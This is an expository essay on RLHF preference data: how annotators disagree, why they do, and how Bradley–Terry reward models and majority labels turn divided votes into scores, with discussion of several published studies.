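Readers are not always good judges of that. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom* (2019), Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues studied students in introductory physics courses at Harvard. For one class, they randomly assigned students to either a polished lecture or a session in which students tried problems in small groups before the instructor went through the solutions. The two groups covered the same material, then swapped methods for a second class on a different topic. After each class, the students rated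 how much they felt they had learned and took a multiple-choice test.

Students scored nearly half a standard deviation higher after the active sessions, but felt that they had learned more from the lectures. The researchers think this is because a fluent lecture is easy to follow, and students mistake that ease for understanding. Struggling with a problem feels like failing to learn, even when it helps. Beginners are especially prone to this mistake because they lack some of the knowledge they need to judge how well they understand a subject. The researchers warned that universities that rely on students' ratings could promote the less effective way of teaching.

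An annotator who picks the explanation that felt clearer is in much the same position as a student rating a lecture. The comparison isn't exact, because the physics students differed in what they did during the class, and the study did not compare two written explanations. A clear paragraph may well teach more than a confusing one, in which case a reader would be right to prefer it. But the result undermines the assumption that how much people like an explanation shows how much they learned from it, when nobody has checked.

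The gap also matters only if the reader wants to learn. Someone who asks why a circuit breaker keeps tripping may only want to know which appliance to unplug. If a short answer helps them get the power back on, it is enough, even if they could not explain the fault the next day.

### Could a comprehension test settle it?

For readers who do want to learn, testing their understanding gives firmer evidence than asking which explanation they prefer. A researcher could recruit people from the intended audience, randomly give each person one of two explanations, and then ask everyone the same questions. The explanation whose readers scored higher would be the better one for that audience. Each person must read only one explanation, because what they learned from the first would affect how well they understood the second.

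This makes tests expensive. Suppose the researcher accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. By a standard approximation, the number of readers needed for each explanation is

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the difference between the two explanations in standard deviations. For a difference of 0.5, about as large as the effects in the teaching studies, the researcher needs 63 readers for each explanation, or 126 for the pair. For a difference of 0.2, the number rises to about 392 for each. The Reddit summarisation project used 64,832 comparisons. Testing that many pairs of explanations with 126 readers each would take about eight million readings.

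Testing readers is more practical as a check on annotators than as a replacement for them. With 200 pairs of explanations and 20 readers for each explanation, or 8,000 readings, the results for any single pair would be too noisy to trust. But the average over all the pairs could show whether readers learn more from the explanations that annotators prefer, even if the advantage were only about a tenth of a standard deviation. A developer could run the check separately for beginners and more advanced readers. If beginners learned less from the preferred explanations, the preference data would be unsafe to use for that audience.

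A comprehension test can show which explanation works better for a given audience and purpose, but the person who designs the test has to choose both. A test on why Adam ate the apple rather than refusing it will favor an explanation about his hunger, while a test on why he chose an apple will favor a different one. The timing of the test also matters, since an explanation that helps people repeat a fact five minutes later may not help them solve a new problem a week later.

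## How often do annotators disagree, and is one of them wrong when they do?

Two annotators comparing the same pair of answers usually disagree 20% to 40% of the time. The rate varies with who the annotators are, which answers they compare and whether they can call a tie.

### Agreement on Reddit summaries

Stiennon and colleagues reported several agreement rates for summaries of Reddit posts, each for a different set of people or pairs.

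| Who judged | Summaries compared | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | All types in the training data | 72% |
| An annotator and a researcher | Both from a small model trained by imitation | 77% |
| Two researchers | Both from the same small model | 73% |
| Two researchers | Both from one RLHF model (the hardest pairs) | about 65% |
| Two researchers | One from an imitation model, one human reference (the easiest pairs) | about 80% |
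| Two researchers | Pairs they had discussed | about 95% |

When the team compared annotators with researchers, it left out pairs on which either person was indifferent. This probably raised the agreement rate, since people tend to be indifferent when two summaries are about equally good.

Annotators agreed with researchers more often than researchers agreed with one another. The difference could easily be chance, since the two figures have standard errors of two and four points. The team had also trained and selected its annotators for agreement with the researchers.

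Where enough annotators had judged the same pairs of summaries, a single annotator matched the researchers 72% of the time, and a majority vote of three raised this to 77%. If opinion on every pair split 83 to 17, two people would agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three would match a researcher about 78% of the time. If instead 44% of pairs were unanimous and the rest split evenly, two people would still agree 72% of the time, but a majority of three would do no better than one annotator. The actual rise is close to that in the first case, so many disagreements were probably on pairs where most people preferred the same summary. The rise doesn't show whether the minority had made a mistake or wanted something else from a summary.

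### Disagreement about chat answers

People also disagree about answers to general chat requests. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual judgements behind two public datasets previously released only with merged labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, with four judgements per pair from a pool of 189 annotators. The annotators chose the better answer or called a tie, and marked whether the better one was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five judgements per pair from roughly 1,000 workers in the United States. The workers scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger one as significant.

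Annotators had diverging preferences on about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, meaning that they favoured different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. HelpSteer2's original release left out pairs with high disagreement, so estimates of how often people disagree based on that version would be too low.

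The more people judge a pair, the more likely it is that at least one dissents. If opinion splits 83 to 17, two annotators disagree 28% of the time, but four are not unanimous 52% of the time. So MultiPref's 39% does not mean that its annotators disagreed more than the Reddit annotators, whose disagreement rate was 28%.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so two annotators who strongly favour opposite answers lower it much more than two who differ by one step on the scale. The result was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Both values are low for data that developers use to train models, though this may be partly due to the pairs of answers rather than the annotators.

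### Close pairs and lopsided pairs

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, picked out two pairs of summaries from the Reddit data, each pair with 22 votes. The votes split 11 to 11 on one pair, which summarises a post about a road trip across the United States. In both summaries, the writer asks whether to revisit places from childhood or go somewhere new, and in one of them the writer also asks for the best route.

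The other pair concerns someone who is dating a married man. The first summary explains that he is separated from his wife but still lives with her, and that none of the writer's friends support the relationship. The second gives his age, leaves out the separation and adds the unclear sentence "This is not what friends see when they look at me". All 22 annotators chose the first summary, which is clearer.

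So annotators on the same project can split evenly over one pair of answers and be unanimous over another. Gooding and Mansoor argue that agreement depends heavily on how much two answers differ in quality. The Bradley–Terry model also predicts this, and the table gives its predictions for different gaps between two scores.

| Gap between scores | Share who choose the better answer | Two annotators agree | At least one of four dissents |
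|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 71% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 40% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 18% |

The Reddit researchers' agreement rates fit this pattern. They agreed on about 80% of pairs that compared a human-written reference summary with one from an imitation model, but only about 65% of pairs where the same RLHF model wrote both.

A developer could therefore raise the agreement rate by pairing good answers with bad ones, without making any annotator more careful. Agreement can also fall as models improve, because annotators agree less often when both answers are sound than when one is plainly defective. Gooding and Mansoor warn against choosing pairs simply to maximise agreement, because a reward model may learn only superficial lessons from easy comparisons.

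Two very different answers can also split the vote evenly. A summary for a patient and one for a scientific reviewer may share no facts and still divide a mixed group of readers equally. The Bradley–Terry model gives such a pair equal scores, just as it does for two summaries that differ by one word.

### What a forced choice hides

An 11–11 vote could come from 22 people who see little difference between the summaries and click on one anyway, or from two groups of 11 who each feel strongly. Researchers can't tell which from the votes alone. It helps to ask people how strongly they feel and to let them say they have no preference. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) let 33 annotators from a computer science course choose "no preference" when comparing 720 pairs of chatbot answers, and they did so 20% of the time.

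An annotator may also think both answers are good. To find out how often this happens, Chua, Lee and colleagues (*Hidden Consensus*, 2026) let people accept or reject each answer separately. They used a language model to turn topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts into prompts, and three models each wrote one answer to every prompt. Twenty Malaysian participants judged the answers to 107 prompts, with three participants per prompt.

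On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two of the three answers had majority support. On a prompt about using Malay at a private company, all three judges accepted an answer with practical workplace advice, and two also accepted one about the tension between the national language and business custom. A rule that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the second. Chua and colleagues argue that such rules hide a wider consensus about what is acceptable.

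The 79% figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If three judges had each accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. Two or more answers had unanimous support on 21.5% of prompts, which is also close to the roughly 18% expected from random judges. With only three judges per prompt, the study can't show that participants shared a view about which answers were acceptable.

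A more reliable result is that individual participants accepted more than one of the three answers to a prompt in 225 of 321 cases (70%). Forcing them to pick one would have hidden their approval of the others. They may still have liked one accepted answer better than another. Being told in the instructions that there was "no single correct answer" may also have encouraged them to accept more. The prompts concerned matters on which people's values differ, such as religion, language and national identity, so the rate could be quite different for summaries of a drug trial.

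### How many annotators does a pair need?

Three or four votes are a poor guide to how opinion on a pair is divided. A 3–1 vote among four people occurs 50% of the time if people in general are evenly split, and 47% of the time if three quarters of them favour one answer, so it barely helps to tell these situations apart. Twenty-two votes distinguish them much better. An 11–11 result has a 17% chance if opinion is evenly split, but less than a 1% chance if three quarters favour one answer.

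*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) summarizes research from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology on a related problem for benchmarks, the test sets that developers use to compare models. The researchers used a simulator based on real collections of human ratings, including about 108,000 social media comments labelled for toxicity and 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety. They varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, and measured how reliably each combination detected a difference they had built into two simulated models.

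The usual one, three or five raters per item were often too few, and reliable results often needed more than ten. For a given budget, adding items was generally better than adding raters for testing whether a model matches the majority's label, but capturing the range of opinion required more raters. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind this work, reports that 1,000 ratings in total or fewer could suffice for every dataset on at least one measure of performance. The smallest sufficient budgets almost always used more than ten raters per item. A thousand ratings would, for example, cover 50 items with 20 raters each.

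Other recent work suggests that even more raters per item are needed. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) found that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common measures. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounts for the tendency of strict raters to be strict on every item. For one measure on the chatbot safety data, this raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100. On the toxicity data, a similar change raised it from 9 to 20.

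These numbers don't carry over directly to RLHF. They come from labels such as "toxic" rather than choices between two answers, and they concern testing models rather than training them. A developer who wants a reward model to learn average opinion can sensibly collect one vote on each of many pairs, as Stiennon and colleagues mostly did, because random errors partly cancel across similar pairs. But one vote per pair can't show which pairs people disagree about.

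### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues also tried to find out why preferences diverge. They read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of them then independently labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes the server and the other imitates its command line |
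| Length | 38% | 44% | Asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer takes 356 words and the other 53 |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Two answers about regional styles of hot pot, one organised as a list and the other under headings |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, one of which brings in the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics |
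| Safety | 16% | 0% | Asked for acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically, one answer objects and the other lists some |
| Capabilities | 4% | 4% | Given a garbled sum, one answer calls it impossible to evaluate and the other tries an interpretation |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | Asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, one answer refuses and the other helps |
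| Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% | Two answers push back in different ways against a question that assumes Latinos are privileged |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% | Two answers to a technical question about number theory, at least one of them faulty |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Annotators often favour longer answers on average, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals frequently disagree about how much detail they want. Readers with different needs and knowledge will disagree about both length and complexity. When a request is unclear, annotators may also interpret it differently and judge the answers accordingly.

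Refusals account for much of the difference between the datasets. Annotators in the MultiPref sample fairly often disagreed about safety or about which of two ways of refusing was better, but the HelpSteer2 sample had no such disagreements. The causes of disagreement therefore depend partly on which requests a dataset contains.

The table doesn't establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. Their list has no entry for annotators who misread an answer, or who had no preference and clicked on one at random. If one answer is long and the other short, a researcher looking for a cause will find length plausible even if the annotator wasn't paying attention. The "errors" in the list are faults in the answers, which annotators may miss or weigh differently. The researchers' own labels agreed only moderately, with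 a kappa of about 0.59 for both datasets. Even so, the table is good evidence that diverging pairs usually contain something reasonable people could disagree about.

### Mistake, difference or no settled preference?

When two annotators disagree, one may have made a mistake, or they may reasonably want different things. Or at least one may have no settled preference and would choose differently on another day. A developer might respond to mistakes by training annotators better or collecting more votes, and to real differences by asking who the answer is for. If an annotator has no settled preference, a reward model can learn little from their choice.

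Some disagreements are clearly mistakes. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who scored the same chatbot reply twice, giving it 1 out of 100 once and 47 the other time. The reply merely repeated the user's words, and the annotator probably hadn't read it carefully when giving it 47. But carelessness is unlikely to explain most disagreement. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the annotators with lower agreement rates, their reward model did not become more accurate. If those annotators had mainly been adding mistakes, removing them should have helped, although having less data may have cancelled out some of the benefit.

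Whether a choice is a mistake also depends on the standard. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes an "extension" model, in which annotators extend the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers could handle themselves. One example is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project that trained models to follow instructions. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the models to their own preferences, and they generally turned down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Under the extension model, an annotator who departs from the designers' choice is wrong, even if most readers would side with the annotator. This standard can be hard to apply when the designers disagree. The researchers on the Reddit project agreed with one another only 73% of the time on the pairs from the small imitation model.

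A person with a settled preference should choose the same answer when shown the same pair again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten people rejudged 75 pairs of answers to their own questions after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Some of the changes may have been to a tie rather than to the other answer, since participants could also call the answers about the same. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but they were judging answers for themselves, so guesses about what another reader would prefer can't explain the changes.

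Such inconsistency limits how often different people can agree. Someone who chooses the answer they lean towards 80% of the time would make the same choice twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. Two people with identical leanings would also agree 68% of the time, slightly less often than the Reddit annotators did, so disagreement on that scale could arise without any difference in taste. This is only an illustration, because the two studies used different tasks. To separate inconsistency from differences between people, researchers need to measure both on the same pairs.

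In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, each annotator chose between answers and, at a different time, scored the same answers separately. The researchers compared each person's direct choice with the preference implied by their scores. The two matched 60% of the time. Two different people made the same direct choice almost as often, 59% of the time. In most of the mismatches, the person had the answers tied in one format but not the other. The same person favoured opposite answers in the two formats in 12% of cases, while two different people favoured opposite answers in 19% of cases when choosing and 14% when scoring.

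People contradicted themselves a little less often than they contradicted one another, which suggests that the disagreements came from both inconsistency and real differences between people. Some of the inconsistency probably came from the change of format, since people comparing two answers can notice things they miss when scoring each one separately. Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that the pairs with large disagreements in one format mostly differed from those in the other, and concluded that disagreement depends more on the task than on the item. But each item had only two annotators, so some large disagreements will have occurred by chance, and those would not be expected to recur.

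Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations scored out of 100, in which one person had scored two identical or nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these cases, the scores were at least 15 points apart. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the first annotator as having no preference and the second as forming one on the spot.

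They examined 44 repeats with large gaps and put 25 in the first category and 14 in the second. These aren't shares of all judgements, because they had selected those 44 for being inconsistent. In about 80% of the 683 cases, the scores were less than 15 points apart.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm flip when the most inconsistent annotators are left out. This figure doesn't measure how often people change their own judgements. The ratings come from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. Another possibility is that someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent because the scale leaves little room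 to vary. If so, leaving out "inconsistent" annotators could remove some who make finer distinctions.

PluriHarms contains evidence that individual annotators are sometimes inconsistent. When the same person rated two wordings of essentially the same request, the scores were more than 30 points apart in 17% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. In 71% of cases, though, the two scores were within 15 points of each other.

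The evidence suggests that annotators disagree for more than one reason. An annotator who prefers an answer because they missed a checkable falsehood in it has made a mistake. When two annotators strongly prefer answers of different length or difficulty, it is more likely that they want different things. Slight preferences are the least reliable, because people often choose differently when asked again a few days later.

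### What does 95% agreement after discussion show?

The Reddit researchers agreed on about 95% of the pairs they had discussed. People can reach agreement by noticing a fact, adopting a common rule or giving way to a colleague, and any of these could produce the same rate. The 95% figure therefore doesn't show that nearly every pair has a better summary that people can find if they take enough care.

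The two summaries about the wedding dress, which split annotators four to three, show how a disagreement can involve both a missed detail and a difference in how people weigh flaws. Someone who missed the invented detail in the broader summary could find it by checking the post. But checking the post can't settle whether inventing a detail is worse than leaving out the trouble with the bridesmaids. If the researchers decided to count invention as worse, they would agree about this pair and others like it, but they would agree just as often under the opposite rule.

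Two groups of researchers could discuss the same pairs, without contact between the groups, to help show whether discussion uncovers facts or creates conventions. The groups should usually reach the same verdicts if discussion mainly uncovers facts. If it mainly creates conventions, each group should agree internally but often differ from the other. The 95% figure comes from a single team, so it can't provide this comparison.

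That team also taught annotators its conventions, through feedback on their choices and instructions it wrote after discussing early disagreements. A shared rule can still be useful because it makes the training data more consistent. Annotators who agree to follow the rule and then don't are making a mistake in their job, but it isn't a mistake for a reader to prefer hearing about the bridesmaids.

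## What does a reward model learn from divided judgements?

A reward model is trained on annotators' choices without their reasons. Suppose 100 annotators compare answers A and B, and 60 of them choose A. The Bradley–Terry model fits these votes best when it gives A a 60% chance of winning, which requires a score gap of log(60/40), or 0.405. A 60–40 split produces this same gap whatever caused the annotators to disagree.

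### Two kinds of 60–40 split

If 60 of 100 annotators pick answer A over answer B, all 100 might be close to indifferent, each with a 60% chance of picking A on any given day. Or 60 might be certain that A is better and the other 40 equally certain that B is. Asking everyone again would distinguish the two cases, but developers rarely do. A standard reward model takes only the prompt and the answer as input, so it has no record of which annotator picked which answer.

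If people are close to indifferent, a reader who gets B instead of A loses almost nothing. If they form two opposed groups, 40 of every 100 readers get an answer they are sure is worse whenever the policy writes A.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity, a passing mistake, and the particular instructions the annotator followed. The same mathematics therefore applies to careless annotators and to careful ones who want different things.

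### Three readers vote

With more than two answers, the fitted scores can also put an answer first that isn't the most valuable overall. For example, the patient, the budget officer and the reviewer might each compare the three summaries of the drug trial, P, O and R, in pairs and vote for whichever is worth more to them.

| Comparison | Patient | Budget officer | Reviewer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
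| P against O | P | O | P | P wins 2–1 |
| P against R | P | P | R | P wins 2–1 |
| O against R | O | O | R | O wins 2–1 |

Taken alone, a 2–1 vote corresponds to a score gap of log 2, or about 0.69. The formula can't give all three pairs that gap, because if P led O by log 2 and O led R by log 2, P would lead R by twice that, about 1.39. The best fit gives P a score of about 0.47, O a score of 0 and R a score of −0.47. These scores predict that P beats O 61% of the time and beats R 72% of the time, but the true figure is 67% for both.

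O has the higher total value, 21 points to 20, but P ranks first because each preference counts as one vote, however large it is. The budget officer prefers O by four points, while the patient prefers P by two and the reviewer prefers P by one.

More votes would not help. If O were worth 6 points to the budget officer instead of 9, all three readers would vote exactly as before, but O's total would fall to 18 and P would have the highest total. Anyone who saw only the votes would have to give the same ranking in both situations, and it would be wrong in one of them. More generally, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons, no fixed method of learning from them can always recover the order of the answers' average values.

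That is a problem only if average value is the right standard, which is open to dispute. Averaging assumes that one point means the same to the patient as to the budget officer, and it lets one person with extreme preferences outweigh several others. Siththaranjan and colleagues say that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Their own example shows the opposite danger. A company trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. If 80% of customers vote against mentioning the grant, the answer that mentions it scores 1.39 lower, no matter how badly the other 20% need the money.

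### What happens when each vote becomes a majority label

Some developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the winner. The three comparisons between the summaries are then recorded as P over O, P over R and O over R, with no sign that a third of the readers disagreed each time.

This changes the size of the fitted gaps. With a single pair and a majority label for A, the loss is log(1 + exp(−g)), where g is the gap in A's favour. The loss is 0.51 at a gap of 0.405, 0.049 at a gap of 3 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. It keeps falling as the gap grows, so no gap is best, and training keeps widening the gap unless something restrains the scores.

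One way to limit the gap is to penalize large scores, for example by adding λ/2 times the sum of their squares to the loss. For one pair with a majority label, the best gap is then about 2.1 if λ is 0.1 and about 3.9 if λ is 0.01, whether the original vote was 60–40 or 99–1. The gap therefore depends on the developer's choice of λ and carries no information about how divided the annotators were.

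The same is true of a pair with only one vote, because a single vote can't show disagreement. Most of the Reddit comparisons had only one vote. A reward model can still learn from such data that opinion is divided, because it scores every answer with the same parameters. If one annotator picks the longer summary in one pair and another picks the shorter summary in a similar pair, the two choices pull the score for length in opposite directions, and the fitted gap stays small. What the model learns therefore depends heavily on whether the data contain many similar pairs and whether the model connects them correctly.

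### The Borda count

The ranking of P, O and R follows a general rule. At the best fit, setting aside any penalty on large scores, each answer's predicted wins must equal its actual wins:

Σ_b P(a preferred to b) = Σ_b (share of annotators who prefer a to b)

Here a is an answer, and both sums run over all its rivals b. Summary P won two thirds of the votes against each of its two rivals, for a total of 1.33 wins, and its fitted probabilities of beating them, 0.61 and 0.72, also add up to 1.33. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the order of the scores must match the order of the actual wins.

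An answer's average share of wins against its rivals is a rescaled version of its Borda count, which a well-known voting rule uses to rank candidates. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda counts if the data are unlimited, the pairs to compare are drawn uniformly at random, large scores carry a small penalty, and the reward model can give each answer any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, except perhaps the penalty. Annotators typically see only a few answers to each prompt, and the model has to estimate the other answers' scores from data on other prompts. The theorem therefore describes the ideal result of standard training, which a real reward model will only approximate.

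They also show that the Borda count equals an answer's average percentile in the annotators' rankings. It therefore ignores how strongly annotators feel. Someone who finds an answer disastrous and someone who finds it slightly worse than the others both rank it last, which lowers its score by the same amount.

A summary's score also depends on which rivals are in the pool, because the score is an average over those rivals. The five facts about the drug trial allow ten possible summaries. If the three readers compare every summary with every other, and a tie counts as half a vote for each side, O wins 65% of its votes and P wins 56%, so O scores higher. The readers' preferences haven't changed, and P still beats O 2–1 when they vote on just those two. P now scores lower because the budget officer and the reviewer prefer several of the new summaries to it, while O is the budget officer's favourite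 and among the patient's top three.

In a real project, the pool is whatever answers the language model wrote when the developer collected the comparisons. A different model, or a different setting for how varied its answers are, could produce a different pool and so reverse the order of two answers that appear in both pools.

Like other voting rules, the Borda count can reward dishonesty. If only P, O and R are in the pool and the budget officer falsely claims to prefer R to P, then P beats O, O beats R and R beats P, each by 2–1. All three scores are then equal, so O, the officer's favourite, moves from second place to a tie for first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that RLHF may be vulnerable to this. The risk seems minor with paid annotators who have no stake in the result, but larger when a company trains on feedback from customers who do.

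### One score for two sets of instructions

In one experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset from Anthropic for which they knew the hidden context. Annotators chose the more helpful and honest answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained standard reward models on each half and on both together.

They then tested the reward models on "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. Each came with one safe and one harmful answer. A separate test measured how often each model agreed with annotators about which of two answers to a harmless request was more helpful.

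| Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model did fairly well on both tests, but it preferred the harmful answer about seven times as often as the model trained only on harmlessness. Helpfulness and harmlessness usually favour the same answer or matter for different requests, so one score can serve both much of the time. The jailbreak prompts bring them into conflict, and one criterion sometimes outweighed the other in the combined score in a way that nobody had decided on. This conflict came from the designers' instructions, but annotators who interpreted "helpful" differently could create a similar one without anyone noticing, since no label would record which interpretation they had used.

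### Can reward models recognise a divided pair?

In theory, a reward model trained on every vote should give the two responses in a pair similar scores when annotators were divided and very different scores when they were unanimous. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models do this on pairs outside the training data. They trained models with 8 billion parameters on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two chat datasets with several judgements per pair. One version was trained on the majority label for each pair and the other on every annotator's vote.

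For each test pair, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to whichever answer it scored higher. This measures the model's confidence, not whether it chose the right answer. In "agreed" pairs, no annotator went against the majority's choice. In "strongly divided" pairs, a subset of diverging pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. The results for MultiPref were as follows.

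| MultiPref pairs | Number | Confidence, majority labels | Confidence, every vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 127 | 78.6% | 66.9% |
| Agreed tie | 141 | 66.3% | 58.0% |
| Diverging | 178 | 79.8% | 66.3% |
| Strongly divided | 74 | 82.0% | 69.0% |
| All test pairs | 500 | 76.2% | 64.7% |

The reward models were as confident about pairs that divided the annotators as about pairs the annotators agreed on, and slightly more confident about the most divided pairs. A model that could predict the votes would have been close to 100% confident about the agreed pairs and between 50% and 75% confident about most of the divided ones.

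HelpSteer2's annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, so Zhang and colleagues could also train models to predict those scores directly. The last two columns give the average gap between the two predicted scores, in points on that scale.

| HelpSteer2 pairs | Number | Confidence, majority labels | Confidence, every vote | Score gap, combined scores | Score gap, every score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
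| Agreed preference | 298 | 75.1% | 71.8% | 0.811 | 0.676 |
| Agreed tie | 117 | 67.3% | 63.1% | 0.412 | 0.340 |
| Diverging | 147 | 72.2% | 67.8% | 0.706 | 0.573 |
| Strongly divided | 69 | 73.1% | 69.4% | 0.834 | 0.692 |
| All test pairs | 576 | 72.5% | 68.8% | 0.683 | 0.565 |

Here the models were slightly less confident on diverging pairs than on agreed ones. For strongly divided pairs, that difference shrank to 2–2.5 percentage points, and the predicted score gaps were slightly larger than for agreed pairs. In both datasets, however, confidence was clearly lower on agreed ties. The models had learned something about recognising equally good answers, but not how to tell when each answer suits different people.

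Zhang and colleagues then tested how well the size of the gap identifies strongly divided pairs. Their measure is the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair that isn't divided, so guessing would give 50%. Their own Bradley–Terry models scored 44% to 46% on MultiPref and 48% to 49% on HelpSteer2, and the models trained to predict scores did no better. Two larger public reward models, Skywork and Nemotron, scored 49% and 40% on MultiPref. With only about 70 strongly divided pairs in each test set, most of these figures are too close to 50% to count as worse than guessing, but none is evidence that the gap helps to find divided pairs. Zhang and colleagues got better results with reward models that predict a spread of scores for each answer.

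Training on every vote did reduce average overconfidence. On MultiPref, the majority-label model was 76% confident on average but matched only 66% of the annotators' individual choices. The model trained on every vote was 65% confident and matched 65%. On HelpSteer2, overconfidence fell from about four percentage points to one. We would expect this if majority labels stretch the gaps. But the average was right only because the model's underconfidence on agreed pairs offset its overconfidence on divided ones.

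It is less clear why the models couldn't tell these pairs apart. One plausible explanation is length, which Zhang and colleagues found to be the most common cause of diverging preferences. If most annotators like more detail, a reward model learns to favour long answers. It then scores a very long answer far above a very short one, even though people are likely to split on such a pair. The models were also fairly small, and each learned from only about ten thousand pairs. A stronger model might learn when annotators disagree about length.

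Replacing the reward model with a general-purpose language model as judge didn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues gave one the pairs with a widely used prompt that allowed it to call a tie. On MultiPref, it picked a winner for 74% of the diverging pairs and 73% of the agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it picked one for 57% of the diverging pairs and 65% of the agreed ones, but the rate for strongly divided pairs was also 65%. When a request is unclear, covering several interpretations and asking the user what they meant can both be reasonable, but a judge gave the first kind of answer an average of 8.5 out of 10 and the second 6.9.

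### Questions with several correct answers

Divided votes on a pair don't show that both answers are correct. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) sorted 150 pairs from six datasets, including the Reddit summaries, by whether the prompt had one correct answer or several. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer, and the researchers compared the average estimate with the prediction of a popular open reward model.

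The correlation was 0.80 for the 44 prompts with a single correct answer and 0.57 for the 106 with several. Part of this difference may be an artefact. If the estimates ranged from nearly nobody to nearly everybody for single-answer prompts but clustered around five out of ten for the others, the second correlation would be lower even if the model were equally accurate on both. But the model's average error was also larger for prompts with several correct answers, at 26 percentage points compared with 16, and clustering alone would not cause that.

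The gap was widest on the two datasets that the reward model had not been trained on, where the correlations were 0.69 and 0.25, although the 0.69 comes from only ten pairs. For the 25 pairs of Reddit summaries, which were similar to its training data, the correlation was 0.47. These figures depend on three people's guesses about what others would prefer, and the reward model is old. They are still some evidence that a reward model is a worse guide to people's preferences when a prompt has several correct answers.

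Padmakumar and colleagues found no such effect for pairs in which one answer paraphrased the other, where the correlation was 0.63, compared with 0.64 for the other pairs. This fits Zhang and colleagues' result for ties, since a reward model can give two near-copies similar scores without any information about their readers.

### Should developers remove contested pairs?

If a reward model learns so little about disagreement from divided pairs, a developer might want to drop them and train only on pairs with clear winners. Gooding and Mansoor tested how the level of agreement in the training data affects a reward model. From the Reddit comparisons that had more than one vote, they built four training sets of 2,000 pairs: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced spread, and one random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested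 it on 1,267 other pairs.

The model trained on the balanced set was the most accurate, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement pairs was clearly the least accurate and the slowest to improve. Its low accuracy is unsurprising, because the label is close to random when the votes on a pair are nearly even.

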